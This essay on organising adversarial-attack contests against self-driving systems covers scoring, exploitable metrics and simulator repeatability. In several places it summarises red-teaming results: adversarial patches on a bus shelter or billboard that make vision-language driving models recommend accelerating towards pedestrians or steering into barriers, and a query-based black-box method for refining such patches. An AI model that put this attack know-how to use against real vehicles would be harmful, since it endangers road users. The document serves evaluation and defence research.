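In both CVPR challenges, competitors could tailor a separate change to each image. MR-CAS placed its characters at the same relative position in all six camera images, which no sign on the street could do. Someone using this attack on a real car would have to alter the images between the cameras and the model. The contest therefore shows a weakness in the models, but the winning entry doesn't show how to make a poster that misleads cars.

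An organiser interested in physical attacks can keep the frames secret and ask for a patch instead. ROAM (2024) did this, hiding the driving images from teams until the contest ended. The images came from various regions and included road layouts and objects that are unusual in the well-known driving datasets. Teams could prepare with those datasets or with simulators, but their patch had to work on unfamiliar streets.

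The organisers scored the patches by two error rates. The false-negative rate is the share of real cars or pedestrians that a detector misses. If a detector misses 300 of 1,000 cars, the rate is 30%. The false-positive rate concerns objects the detector reports that aren't there. It needs a more careful definition, because nobody can count the places in an image where there is no car. An organiser could report the number of false cars per image instead.

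The contest rules also don't specify where in the image the patch goes, although a patch over a car's rear window hides part of the car whatever pattern the patch has. Because each image is treated separately, a good score doesn't show that the patch would keep working as a car approaches.

### Why fooling frames is not enough

The stop-sign task planned for DEF CON in 2022 illustrates this, because its target includes a tracker. number6 named Apollo, Autoware and the driver-assistance system OpenPilot as possible sources for it.

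Suppose the tracker drops an object after five missed frames in a row, and the attack hides the sign in 80% of frames. If frames were independent, the chance that the attack hides the sign in all of five given consecutive frames would be 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The chance of at least one such streak in 20 frames would be 92%. The tracker would then drop the sign, but it could pick it up again at the next detection.

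For a simple driving program without a tracker, the same 80% success rate can be far less useful. In the truck example, the patch had to work in 37 consecutive frames, because the car brakes after a single detection and doesn't release the brake. If the patch's success in each frame were independent of the others, the chance of that would be 0.8³⁷, or about 1 in 4,000.

Real frames are not independent, because consecutive frames show the patch at almost the same size and angle, in the same light. If the patch works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. As the car approaches, the view changes gradually, and the patch may stop working for a whole stretch of road. The overall percentage of frames in which the patch works doesn't show where these stretches are.

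A car approaching a stop sign from 50 metres away at 10 metres per second records 100 frames, half a metre apart. Two patches can each hide the sign from the detector in 80 of these frames but affect the car differently. The first lets the detector see the sign in every fifth frame. The tracker drops a sign only after five misses in a row, so it keeps this one and the car stops. The second lets the detector see the sign in the first 20 frames and then hides it completely. The tracker drops the sign when the car is still more than 35 metres away, and the car drives past it.

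An organiser can account for much of this without a live simulation. The frames must be closely spaced and in order, and the target must include the tracker and the braking rule. The organiser then checks whether the target commands braking while the car could still stop. For a hiding attack, this works with frames from a car that drove on at a steady speed. Attacks that change the car's path require a closed-loop test.

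### Three driving models on the same frames

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested sequences of frames from CARLA on three vision-language models that recommend driving actions: OmniDrive, LeapVAD and Dolphins, which was the hidden model in the CVPR 2026 challenge.

In the first scenario, the car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 kilometres per hour while someone is walking across. A patch of one square metre on a bus shelter is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the second, the car travels along a motorway at 85 kilometres per hour. A patch on a billboard, two metres by one, is meant to make the model recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier. The researchers took 8 to 12 frames from each approach, half a second apart, and counted those in which the model recommended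 the dangerous action:

| Model | Crossing | Motorway | Both, without an adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 3.8% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 6.3% |

The attack didn't require access to the models' parameters. The researchers estimated how to improve a patch by trying small random changes, which took about 6,000 queries per patch by their count. A competitor limited to 40 submissions could not make that many queries on a contest server, but could make them on their own computer with a copy of the model.

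Fernandez and colleagues also measured the longest streak of consecutive frames in which each attack worked, with averages ranging from 6.2 to 7.8 frames. If a patch had a 75% chance of working in each of ten independent frames, its longest streak would average about five. The difference suggests that successes cluster, although the comparison is rough because the number of frames varied. Fernandez and colleagues also accounted for the relationship between frames from the same approach in their significance tests.

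The streaks don't fit the described scene very well. A car travelling at 85 kilometres per hour takes 3.4 seconds to cover the 80 metres over which the billboard is visible. That allows about seven frames half a second apart, fewer than the 8 to 12 reported and LeapVAD's average streak of 7.8 on the motorway. Either the frames were closer together than stated or the car was slower.

The researchers conclude that requiring three to five frames to agree before the car acts would not help. They tested frames half a second apart, so they can't be sure this holds for a tracker, which works on every frame. A camera that records 20 frames per second captures nine more between each tested pair, and the attack may have failed in some of those.

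The study also shows how much a result can depend on which output the organiser scores. At the crossing, LeapVAD's descriptions still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of the attacked frames, yet the model recommended accelerating in 68.4%, so both must have occurred in at least 16.6%. A contest that scored only missed pedestrians would count those frames as failed attacks. However, the study detected mentions by searching for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing", so "no pedestrian ahead" would presumably count as a detection.

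Although Fernandez and colleagues describe their experiments as closed-loop, they report only recommendations and descriptions, not collisions or changes of course. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that, in tests with real vehicles, its attack reduced route completion by 61.11% and the car hit an obstacle vehicle carrying the patches. Attacks on vision-language models can therefore affect driving, but the percentage of fooled frames doesn't predict by how much.

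### Finding the altered frames

AutoDriving CTF has also used recorded frames in a task where players investigate an attack instead of carrying one out. In the lidar forensics task that Dark Tangent posted for 2021, players receive a series of lidar frames from before an incident and must identify the frame or frames that the attacker altered. Each frame is a point cloud, a set of positions at which the laser hit something.

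At the easiest level, the attacker has removed every point from a frame. A player can find the frame by counting the points or looking at the file sizes. At the harder levels, the attacker has shifted the whole point cloud or added false points to it.

A shifted frame contains a normal number of points, so the player has to compare it with the frames before and after it. Suppose the car drives at 10 metres per second and the lidar records ten frames per second. Walls and parked cars should then move by about one metre from each frame to the next. If they all jump three metres sideways in one frame and back in the next, the frame with the jump is almost certainly false. A smaller shift is harder to find because the car's own turns and the sensor's errors can hide it, so the organiser can adjust the difficulty by changing only the size of the shift.

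False points added to a real scene may contradict it. A solid object normally blocks the laser, so there should be few points directly behind it. If a car appears in the point cloud and the wall behind it is still complete, the car is probably fake. A careful organiser can remove the wall points behind the car, so players have to notice instead that the car appeared suddenly.

It doesn't matter in this task that the car can't react, because the incident is already over. The organiser also knows which frames are false and can check an answer immediately, as in an ordinary CTF. The main loophole is guessing. If one frame in 100 is false and attempts are unlimited, players can find it with a short script and no knowledge of lidar. To prevent this, the organiser can limit attempts, or alter several frames and accept only the complete list. With three false frames among 100, there are 161,700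 possible answers.

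## Scoring an attack

An attack task has no answer key, so the organiser needs a rule that turns a drive or a model's outputs into a score. Competitors will optimise for whatever the rule measures.

### A yes-or-no verdict

AutoDriving CTF uses the simplest scoring rule. The server checks whether the car hit a truck or left its lane, and every success in a task earns the same points. Beginners don't have to study a formula, but teams have no reason to improve an attack that already works. To rank teams that solved the same tasks, the organiser needs a second criterion, such as who finished first.

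Small differences near the threshold can also determine whether an attack earns full points or none. In the earlier truck example, a car at 12 metres per second can just stop if it recognises the truck from 18 metres away. A patch that hides the truck until the car is 17 metres away causes a collision at about 3.5 metres per second. A patch that hides it until 6 metres causes a collision at the full 12 metres per second, with twelve times as much energy. Both patches earn full points, but a patch that lets the car recognise the truck at 18.5 metres earns none.

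### Detection accuracy

SafeBench's two perception tracks measure mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for object detectors. The calculation starts with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by a detected box and the real object's box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and its IoU reaches a set threshold.

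The software then sorts all detections of one class by the detector's confidence and goes down the list. At each step it calculates precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its average over all classes. SafeBench also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Attackers try to lower the final score and defenders try to raise it. Another copy of SafeBench's rules lists IoU and accuracy as the measures for the defence track, so competitors would have needed to know which copy was valid.

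Very different attacks can get the same mAP. Suppose a detector marks every car in the test perfectly, with an mAP of 1. One attack hides 60% of the cars and leaves the other detections unchanged, which lowers the mAP to 0.4. Another hides no cars but shifts every box sideways by a fifth of its width. The IoU is then two thirds, high enough for only four of the ten IoU thresholds that mAP averages over, so the mAP is again 0.4. A real car would probably still brake for the shifted boxes. An organiser who cares about missed objects should therefore use a single low threshold or count the misses.

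Phantom objects may not affect the score, even though the self-driving car might brake for them. If the detector assigns phantoms lower confidence than real cars, they come last in the ranking and don't change the area under the precision-recall curve.

### Collision rate

If the target drives or plans a path, the organiser can measure the share of runs that end in a collision. The WACV challenge ranks entries by this collision rate, calculated from planned paths. The rate is easy to explain and closer to actual harm than a detector's accuracy.

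A score based on collisions also depends on how much traffic the organiser has put in the scene. An attack that makes the car swerve into the opposite lane, or stop for no reason on a motorway, counts only if the car and another vehicle collide. Many organisers therefore combine several measures.

### SafeBench's planning score

In both planning tracks, SafeBench measures the collision rate, the distance driven off the road, the distance from the planned route, the incomplete part of the route, and the running time. The final score is based on these five metrics, but the rules don't give their weights.

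The best available clue is Xu and colleagues' paper on the SafeBench platform, which gives weights for a similar score with ten metrics. The last column of this table shows how much each challenge metric would count if the organisers kept the same proportions:

| Metric | Weight in the ten-metric score | Share among the five |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.495 | 67% |
| Distance off the road | 0.099 | 13% |
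| Closeness to the route | 0.050 | 7% |
| Route completion | 0.050 | 7% |
| Time to finish | 0.050 | 7% |
| Running red lights, running stop signs | 0.099 each | Not used |
| Acceleration, turning rate, lane invasions | 0.020 each | Not used |

The platform first divides each metric by a maximum value, such as 60 for time, and reverses the metrics for which lower is better. The weighted sum then lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means perfect driving.

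An agent that collides less often can still get a lower composite score. In the platform's dangerous scenarios, an agent trained with DDPG had a collision rate of 78.0%, compared with 82.9% for one trained with SAC, but its overall score was 0.489, compared with 0.499 for the SAC agent. The DDPG agent drove about four times as far off the road and completed 47% of its routes on average, compared with 65% for the SAC agent.

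These weights would also let a parked car win a defence track. A car that never moves runs no red lights, stays on its route and has no collisions unless something hits it. Even with zero points for completion and time, it would score about 0.90 on the ten-metric formula. Xu and colleagues' best trained agent scored 0.848 in benign scenarios. There is no record of anyone submitting a parked car to the challenge, and the organisers' actual weights may have prevented one from winning. Under the same formula, an attacker would gain very little by making the car stop.

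### The CARLA driving score

CARLA's driving score has the opposite problem, because a halt costs the car a great deal. The score for one route is

*R* × *P*,

where *R* is the percentage of the route completed and *P* is an infraction penalty that starts at 1. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, every infraction multiplies *P* by a fixed factor. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign.

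The current version, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, uses

*P* = 1 / (1 + Σ *cn*),

where *n* is the number of infractions of one type and *c* is that type's coefficient. The coefficients for the same five infractions are 1.0, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.25. Both versions rank these outcomes in a way that would be odd for an attack contest:

| What the attacked car does | Score, version 1.0 | Score, version 2.1 |
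|---|---|---|
| Halts for good at 40% of the route, no infractions | 40 | 40 |
| Hits a pedestrian and finishes | 50 | 50 |
| Hits another vehicle and finishes | 60 | 58.8 |
| Crawls along the whole route, no other infractions | 100 | 38.5 |
| Drives 10 metres of a 1-kilometre route off the road and finishes | 99 | 99 |

If the lowest driving score wins, harmlessly stopping the car 40% of the way along its route would beat causing a collision. Stopping it at the starting line would be even better for the attacker, since the score would be zero.

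The crawling car loses points in version 2.1 because, after each quarter of the route, CARLA now penalises cars that drive much more slowly than nearby traffic. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each penalty could multiply the score by as little as 0.7. Four penalties of that size reduce a score of 100 to 24, less than half the score of a car that hits a pedestrian and drives on.

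Steering attacks do badly under this score. CARLA deducts only the percentage of the route that the car drives off the road, so driving ten metres on the pavement loses the car about one point if it hits nothing.

The score can show little about how an attack affected the driving, as two of Sahu and colleagues' runs with TransFuser illustrate. Under strong electromagnetic interference in every frame, the car covered about three metres of a 1,130-metre route, with no infractions, and scored 0.26. Under constant blur, it covered 65% of the route but scored 0.13, because its infraction penalty was 0.0019, roughly equivalent to a dozen collisions with vehicles.

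An organiser who uses the driving score should at least rank attacks that stop the car separately from attacks that make it crash. This requires no extra simulation, because CARLA's results file lists each infraction along with the score.

### Scoring by severity

*Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* criticises existing metrics because they cannot compare the severity of different failures. It proposes a measure, QED, that also considers how well a car keeps to the centre of its lane, whether it weaves and whether it follows the speed limit. QED describes driving quality in more detail, but scores in an attack contest also need to separate a bump from a serious crash.

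The simulator knows the speed at impact, so the organiser can use that directly. A simple rule for the truck task would be

100 × (*v*/*u*)²,

where *v* is the impact speed and *u* the speed before braking. The square makes the score proportional to the energy of the crash. A patch that works until the car is 17 metres from the truck would score 8, one that works down to 10 metres would score 67, and one that works down to 6 metres would score 100. Teams would then have a reason to improve a patch that already causes a collision.

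Different kinds of harm are harder to compare. The organiser has to decide how many points a pedestrian collision is worth compared with a crash between two cars, or how dangerous it is to stop on a motorway. If the organiser adds up the points for every event in a run, a series of scrapes can outscore one fatal collision. Counting only the most serious event avoids this. The organiser can also rank outcomes by category, with pedestrian collisions first, and use impact speed only to rank outcomes within a category. The organiser must still choose the order of the categories, but doesn't have to decide how many points each is worth relative to the others.

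### Subtracting the clean run

Some failures would happen without the attack, whatever the score measures. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, proposed subtracting these failures and tested the idea in a small laboratory experiment. They placed a green vase in front of a camera and tried to hide it from the detector YOLOv2 with printed patches two inches square. They recorded 500 frames in each of 20 conditions, which combined five distances, two positions and two light bulbs.

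For one condition, the score of a patch is

(*f* − *g*) / *n*,

where *f* is the number of detections without a patch, *g* the number with the patch and *n* the number of frames. The final score is the average over all conditions. It is 1 if the detector always finds the vase without the patch and never with it.

The researchers tested three optimised patches and a square of plain white paper. The miss rates below follow from their published counts:

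| Patch | Frames in which the detector missed the vase | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0 |
| Optimised on two image collections | 76% | 0.536 |
| Optimised on one image collection | About 69% | 0.424 |
| Optimised on one collection with a simpler objective | 36% | 0.135 |
| Plain white | 46% | 0.241 |

If the baseline weren't subtracted, the best patch would get credit for hiding the vase in 76% of frames, although the detector already missed it in 22% with nothing in the way. The subtraction can change the ranking only when entries face different scenes or targets, because otherwise every entry has the same baseline.

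The white patch is the more revealing control. It scored higher than one of the optimised patches, whose pattern evidently made it less effective than a blank one. It also scored almost half as high as the best patch, probably because any piece of paper hides part of the vase. A cautious organiser can run both a blank patch and a random-noise patch like the one Wong and colleagues used, and credit attacks only for failures beyond those that the more harmful control causes.

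Scores can also be negative, when an attack improves the system's performance. With an LED bulb and the vase one inch behind the mounting surface, the detector never found the vase without a patch but found it in all 500 frames with the white patch. In Sahu and colleagues' tests, InterFuser scored 74.24 in its clean run and 100 under mild interference in every fourth frame, so subtracting the second score from the first gives that attack −25.76 points.

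A low score may therefore mean that the patch is weak or that the target was already failing. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero acknowledge this limitation. In their experiment, even a perfect patch could have scored at most 0.777. This is another reason to count only conditions that the target passes without an attack.

An organiser should count the frames with at least one detection, rather than the total number of detections. In one condition of the experiment, the detector found the vase twice in nearly every frame, for a total of 955 detections in 500 frames. The formula counted them all, which lowered the second patch's score from about 0.47 to 0.424.

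The ranking is tentative. The 500 frames in each condition show a motionless scene, so they contain little more information than one frame. When the researchers compared the two positions, none of the four patches had a score significantly different from zero.

### Combining scenes and targets

A competition with several targets has to combine the results into one ranking. The precedent is a contest on image classifiers that Google Brain organised in 2017 for the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes its rules. Attack teams submitted programs that altered images, and defence teams submitted classifiers. In the final round, the organisers ran 156 attacks on 5,000 images, then ran 107 defences on every altered image.

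An attack earned one point each time it fooled one defence on one image. With *D* defences and *N* images, its score was

(1/*DN*) Σ [*d*(*a*(*x*)) ≠ *y*],

where the sum runs over all defences *d* and all images *x*, *a*(*x*) is the altered image and *y* is the correct label. The bracket is 1 if the defence gives a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. A defence earned a point for every correct answer, averaged over all attacks and images. Attacks in a separate track had to produce one particular wrong label.

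After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated worst-case scores, which were each defence's lowest accuracy against any attack and each attack's lowest success rate against any defence.

| Entry | Average score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in 1st place | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Defence in 24th place | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Untargeted attack in 1st place | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Untargeted attack in 2nd place | 77.7% | 34.1% |

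The defence with the best average score failed almost completely against one of the attacks. A real attacker would choose that attack, so the worst-case score is more informative than the average for anyone relying on the defence. The defence in 24th place had the best worst-case score.

The average also depends on who enters. If half the defence teams submit slightly modified versions of the same published model, an attack tuned to that model will score well. The worst case avoids this but can be too harsh to rank entries. Every targeted attack in the contest had a worst-case score of zero. In a driving contest, a single unlucky run could also determine the worst case. Averaging each entry's worst few scenarios would be a reasonable compromise, and the organiser can publish the overall average next to it.

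Scoring every attack against every driving agent takes a lot of computing time. Twenty attacks on ten agents in 20 scenarios require 4,000 drives, or about 33 hours on one machine at 30 seconds per drive. Kurakin and colleagues used 100 virtual machines for a contest that needed much less computation. A driving contest could test all attacks against two or three agents and run only the finalists against the rest.

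Averages can mislead when the score is the product of route completion and an infraction penalty. Suppose a car finishes one route with a penalty of 0.2 and stops 10% of the way through another without infractions. Its driving scores are 20 and 10, which CARLA averages to 15. Multiplying the average completion of 55% by the average penalty of 0.6 would give 33.

### Crashes and time-outs

Software can fail during a test for reasons unrelated to driving. Kurakin and colleagues scored attacks only against defences that processed every image, so attackers gained nothing by making a classifier crash or time out. They likewise scored defences only against attacks that processed every image. The published point totals imply that these rules excluded two of the 107 defences and 11 of the 156 attacks.

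Each program had 500 seconds to process a batch of 100 images. After that, the organisers moved on to the next batch, and the program got no points for the images it had not processed. Four of the five best untargeted attacks took between 421 and 497 seconds for a typical batch, so the time limit probably influenced their design.

In a driving contest, the organiser has to distinguish a car that has stopped moving from software that has stopped working. CARLA ends a route if the car does nothing for 180 seconds of simulated time, if the agent's code produces an error, or if communication with the simulator fails for 60 seconds. All three leave the car with low route completion and therefore a low score. If attackers earn points for low scores, a competitor could win the GPS task by sending a value that the agent's software can't read.

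Only the first of these events is a result of driving. After a software error, the organiser should discard the run and repeat it. If the agent's software crashes every time it meets a particular entry, someone should look at the cause. Organisers of a security contest may want to reward entries that trigger such a bug, but in a separate task from misleading the car.

### How entrants exploit a score

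Participants in the CARLA leaderboard, an ordinary driving contest, found that they could score higher by ending a run early than by trying to finish the route. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) showed theoretically that the scoring formula encouraged this and proposed a change.

The long routes of that version contain around 100 hazards each. Suppose an agent hits another vehicle at every tenth hazard. Each collision multiplies the score by 0.60, so finishing the route scores 0.6 out of 100. Stopping after a fifth of the route, with two collisions, scores 7.2, which is twelve times as high even though the agent drives no better.

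In March 2025, CARLA replaced the multiplied factors with the current formula so that agents would no longer score higher by stopping early. The same agent now gets 12.5 for finishing and 8.3 for stopping after a fifth of the route. Stopping early can still score higher in some cases, though. A car that has covered 80% of its route without an infraction scores 80 if it stops there, but 58.8 if it continues, hits a vehicle and then finishes.

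Shorter routes make such calculations less useful. Zimmerlin and colleagues also tested their agent on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes of about 150 metres with one dangerous situation each. Besides the driving score, Bench2Drive reports a success rate that counts only routes with a perfect score of 100, so an early stop is always a failure. The agent had an average driving score of 84.21 but a success rate of 67.27%.

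If the simulation varies between runs, yes-or-no scoring lets entrants succeed with an unreliable attack by resubmitting it. A patch that works in one run out of ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 submissions. The organiser can require several successes in a row or score only the last submission.

Hidden tests help against some kinds of exploitation. Kurakin and colleagues released 1,000 images for practice and kept the 5,000 final images secret. They also randomly chose one of four limits on pixel changes for each batch and trimmed every altered image to that limit, so no team could gain by exceeding it. However, hidden tests don't help against a flaw in the scoring formula, such as a higher score for stopping early, which applies on secret routes too.

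Secondary metrics are better at exposing such flaws. If the organiser publishes collisions, impact speeds and route completion next to the main score, an attack that merely parks the car is easy to spot. These figures should not all count towards the ranking, or competitors will optimise them too, but they can serve as conditions for eligibility. In a task about causing crashes, for instance, an entry could be eligible only if the car was moving at or above a set speed when it hit something.

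Reviewers should also watch videos of the leading entries before the organiser announces a winner. Ten entries with 20 runs each, at 30 seconds per run, take 100 minutes to watch. Reviewers can see when a car hit the truck because of a rendering error, or stopped because the patch contains a picture of a pedestrian.

Written reports help reviewers understand results that a video can't explain. The CARLA challenge invited all participants to submit up to four pages and a video, while the CVPR 2026 contest ranked only teams that submitted a report. A report should describe how the team made the attack and which alternatives it tried. If the team also submits its code, the organiser can check whether the attack works for the stated reason.

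A general ban on unsporting behaviour is less dependable. The CARLA leaderboard's terms allow its organisers to exclude teams that violate the spirit of the leaderboard, and the organisers said that stopping early did so. They still changed the scoring formula, and warned against comparing scores from before and after the change.

Organisers can find many of these flaws before the contest opens. They can list a dozen possible outcomes, from a harmless halt to a fatal crash, rank them by seriousness, and calculate the score for each. If the halt scores higher than the crash, they should change the formula.

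## Making runs repeatable

Even a sensible scoring formula is of little use if the same patch can earn 100 points on one run and none on the next. Organisers should aim to ensure that the same entry gets the same result twice, that all entries face the same test, and that outsiders can rerun the contest years later. Each of these goals takes separate work. A server that scores an entry the same way every time is still unfair if one team faces easier traffic than another, and even a fair contest may be impossible to rerun once the organiser has switched off the server.

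### Where variation enters

The length of the simulator's time steps can make runs vary. Video games often use a variable step, equal to the time the computer took to produce the previous frame. In a contest, the car's movement would then depend on how fast the server was. Suppose a car brakes from 12 metres per second at 6 metres per second squared, which should take exactly 12 metres. The simplest way to calculate the distance covered in each step is to multiply the car's speed at the start of the step by the step's length. The car then takes 12.6 metres to stop with steps of 0.1 seconds, but 12.12 metres with steps of 0.02 seconds. Physics engines usually calculate more accurately, but the length of the step still has some effect.

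The exchange of data between the simulator and the driving software also makes runs vary. If the simulator doesn't wait for the software, a car at 12 metres per second travels 0.6 metres before it gets a command that took 50 milliseconds to compute, and 1.8 metres if the command took 150 milliseconds.

The traffic is often random too. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA doesn't record how many vehicles and pedestrians it actually placed in the scene. Two runs with the same settings can therefore have different traffic without the organiser noticing.

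Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) argues that rounding alone doesn't cause variation, since the same program on the same hardware makes the same errors if it calculates in the same order. Graphics cards do many calculations in parallel, and a different card or a busy machine can change that order. The paper also advises controlling how fast the engine loads textures, which matters for adversarial patches because a texture may look blurred until it has fully loaded.

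The target system may also use random numbers. A language model can choose its words at random from the likely ones, and a diffusion planner starts from random noise.

### Reducing the variation

The organiser should first set a fixed time step, such as the 0.05 seconds that CARLA normally uses, and turn on synchronous stepping. The simulator then advances by one step, sends the sensor data and waits for the agent's commands before it continues. A slow agent makes the run take longer but doesn't change the drive. But an agent that needs a full second to process a frame also drives as if it reacted instantly. If reaction time matters, the organiser can add a fixed delay to every command.

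A seed is a number that determines the sequence a random number generator produces. The traffic, the scenario and the agent should each have their own generator and seed. If they share a generator, an attack that makes the agent draw one extra number changes every later draw, including those for cars unrelated to the attack.

Containers, such as the Docker images that SafeBench's entrants submitted, give the software the same environment on every server. They still use the host's graphics card and driver, so all the servers should have the same card model and driver version. The organiser should also pin every software version, so that each installation uses one exact release instead of the latest one.

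These measures don't remove all variation in CARLA. Chance and colleagues also tried several game engine settings meant to make it more deterministic, but none helped much.

### How much CARLA varies

Chance and colleagues used CARLA 0.9.6 in synchronous mode with a fixed step of 0.05 seconds. They set up six situations at a T-junction, in which vehicles and pedestrians followed fixed routes, and repeated each one 1,000 times. They also ran other software on the same computer to raise the load on its processor and graphics card to as much as 95%. For every moment of the simulation, they calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position across the repeats. These are the largest values:

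| Situation | All runs | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, one vehicle hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

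An organiser can avoid much of the variation by keeping the computing load moderate and ending each run at the first collision. The car's position may still vary by a few centimetres before a collision, but this will rarely change a verdict in the truck task unless the car stops just short of the truck.

Large deviations can also be rare. In a preliminary experiment, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, but the other three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. An organiser who ran the same setup 100 times would have had only a 26% chance of seeing at least one of these deviations.

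Results vary more when a complete agent drives through traffic. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran 128 scenarios ten times each with the agent TransFuser++ in CARLA 0.9.10.1. They found that 31.3% of the scenarios were flaky, meaning that the number of violations of any kind differed between runs. At one four-way junction where the agent met another car, the runs ended in four different ways: the agent drove through safely, hit the car, got stuck facing it, or got stuck and then caused several collisions while trying to get away.

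In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeated the experiment with CARLA 0.9.15 and the 220 short routes of Bench2Drive. They report that 96 routes, or 43.6%, were flaky. The number of collisions with other vehicles and the penalties for driving too slowly varied considerably, while violations at red lights and stop signs hardly varied. This suggests that a stop-sign task on an empty road would be much easier to repeat than CrashMe, in which competitors steer one car among others.

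The 43.6% probably overstates the problem for a contest with yes-or-no verdicts, because a route counts as flaky even if the car has one collision in some runs and two in others. The sensor data and driving commands from repeated runs also differed less than their reported similarity suggests. The average similarity fell below 10% after 12 seconds, but it was calculated by multiplying the similarities of about 480 successive observations and commands, so an average similarity of 99.5% per item is enough to bring the product down to about 10%.

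In 217 of the 220 scenarios, repeated runs began to differ within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause is how CARLA sets up the scene. An organiser can compare each run's starting positions with those of a reference run and restart if they differ.

In a simpler simulator, MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The MetaDrive tests used a different agent and different scenarios, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the simulator.

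Results from other setups range even more widely. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) tested five combinations of simulator and driving software, using the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. The pass-or-fail verdict changed between runs in 1% to 74% of tests, depending on the setup and the safety requirement. The setup that tested only lane keeping was the most stable. In one CARLA test, the car drove normally in one run, but in another it left the road, crossed a car park and crashed into a building.

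Fixing the traffic seed doesn't guarantee repeatable runs. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same traffic seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine produced different results. An average score would match neither outcome, so organisers should publish the result of each run as well as the average.

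*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of simulated tests that gave inconsistent results. Contest organisers can likewise remove scenarios whose results vary between runs even without an attack, provided they do so before the contest. Removing scenarios that become unstable only under attack may discard those in which an attack sometimes works.

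### Rush Hour and the wrong time step

The Rush Hour task from UMDCTF 2026, a hacking contest, shows how much the time step can affect an attack. The target was a small driving program that steered towards a goal using eight numbers, including its speed and its distance from the goal. Competitors submitted a neural network with 280 parameters that slightly changed these numbers at every step. They won if the car came within two metres of a different place, chosen by the organisers, in 60 seconds or less.

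Competitors got the driving program and a local copy of the simulator. According to one competitor's write-up, *UMDCTF 2026*, an automatic search soon found a network that worked locally with the default time step of 0.1 seconds. The car reached the target after 90 steps, or 9 seconds, but the same network ran out of time on the scoring server.

The competitor then saw from the times in the server's status messages that the server's steps were only about 0.02 seconds long. The same network still worked locally with steps of 0.05 seconds but failed with steps of 0.02 seconds. With the shorter step, the driving program and the attack both acted five times as often, and the car took a different path. The competitor repeated the search with the shorter step, found four networks that worked locally, and submitted one, which won on the server.

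The competitor considered the mismatch the twist of the challenge, though the organisers don't seem to have said whether they intended it. A deliberate mismatch would have some appeal, because it penalises attacks that work only under one exact set of conditions and teaches competitors not to trust a simulator blindly. But a team that doesn't think to check the time step may spend hours improving an attack that was never the problem. An organiser can avoid this by announcing that the step may lie anywhere between 0.02 and 0.1 seconds, then testing every entry at the same few values in that range.

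The server's steps also seem to have been uneven, probably because their length depended on how fast the computer was running. The first three times in the log are about 0.0199, 0.0422 and 0.0639 seconds, so the steps vary by roughly a tenth. If the computer's speed did affect them, a borderline entry could have won on one attempt and lost on the next, which is unfair even if the difference from the local simulator was intentional.

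### How many runs are enough

Since some variation usually remains, the organiser has to run each entry several times. Suppose an attack succeeds in all of *n* independent runs. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of this is *pⁿ*. The usual two-sided 95% confidence interval has as its lower bound the value of *p* for which

*pⁿ* = 0.025.

| Successes | Lower bound of the true success rate |
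|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | 29% |
| 5 out of 5 | 48% |
| 10 out of 10 | 69% |
| 35 out of 35 | 90% |
| 100 out of 100 | 96% |

The three successes in a row that Wong and colleagues got with their stopping patch could therefore have come from an attack that fails more often than it works.

Ranking entries takes even more runs. If two attacks each succeed in 70% of runs and the organiser runs each ten times, their results have a 46% chance of differing by at least two successes. Ranking an attack with eight successes above one with six may therefore be no better than chance. The organiser can declare a tie or run both attacks again, but should set the number of extra runs beforehand.

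Counting only an attacker's best run would also be wrong. When Amini and colleagues repeated each test and kept the worst driving result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with a single run. Some of these failures may be very rare, and the attacker would get credit for failures that happened by chance.

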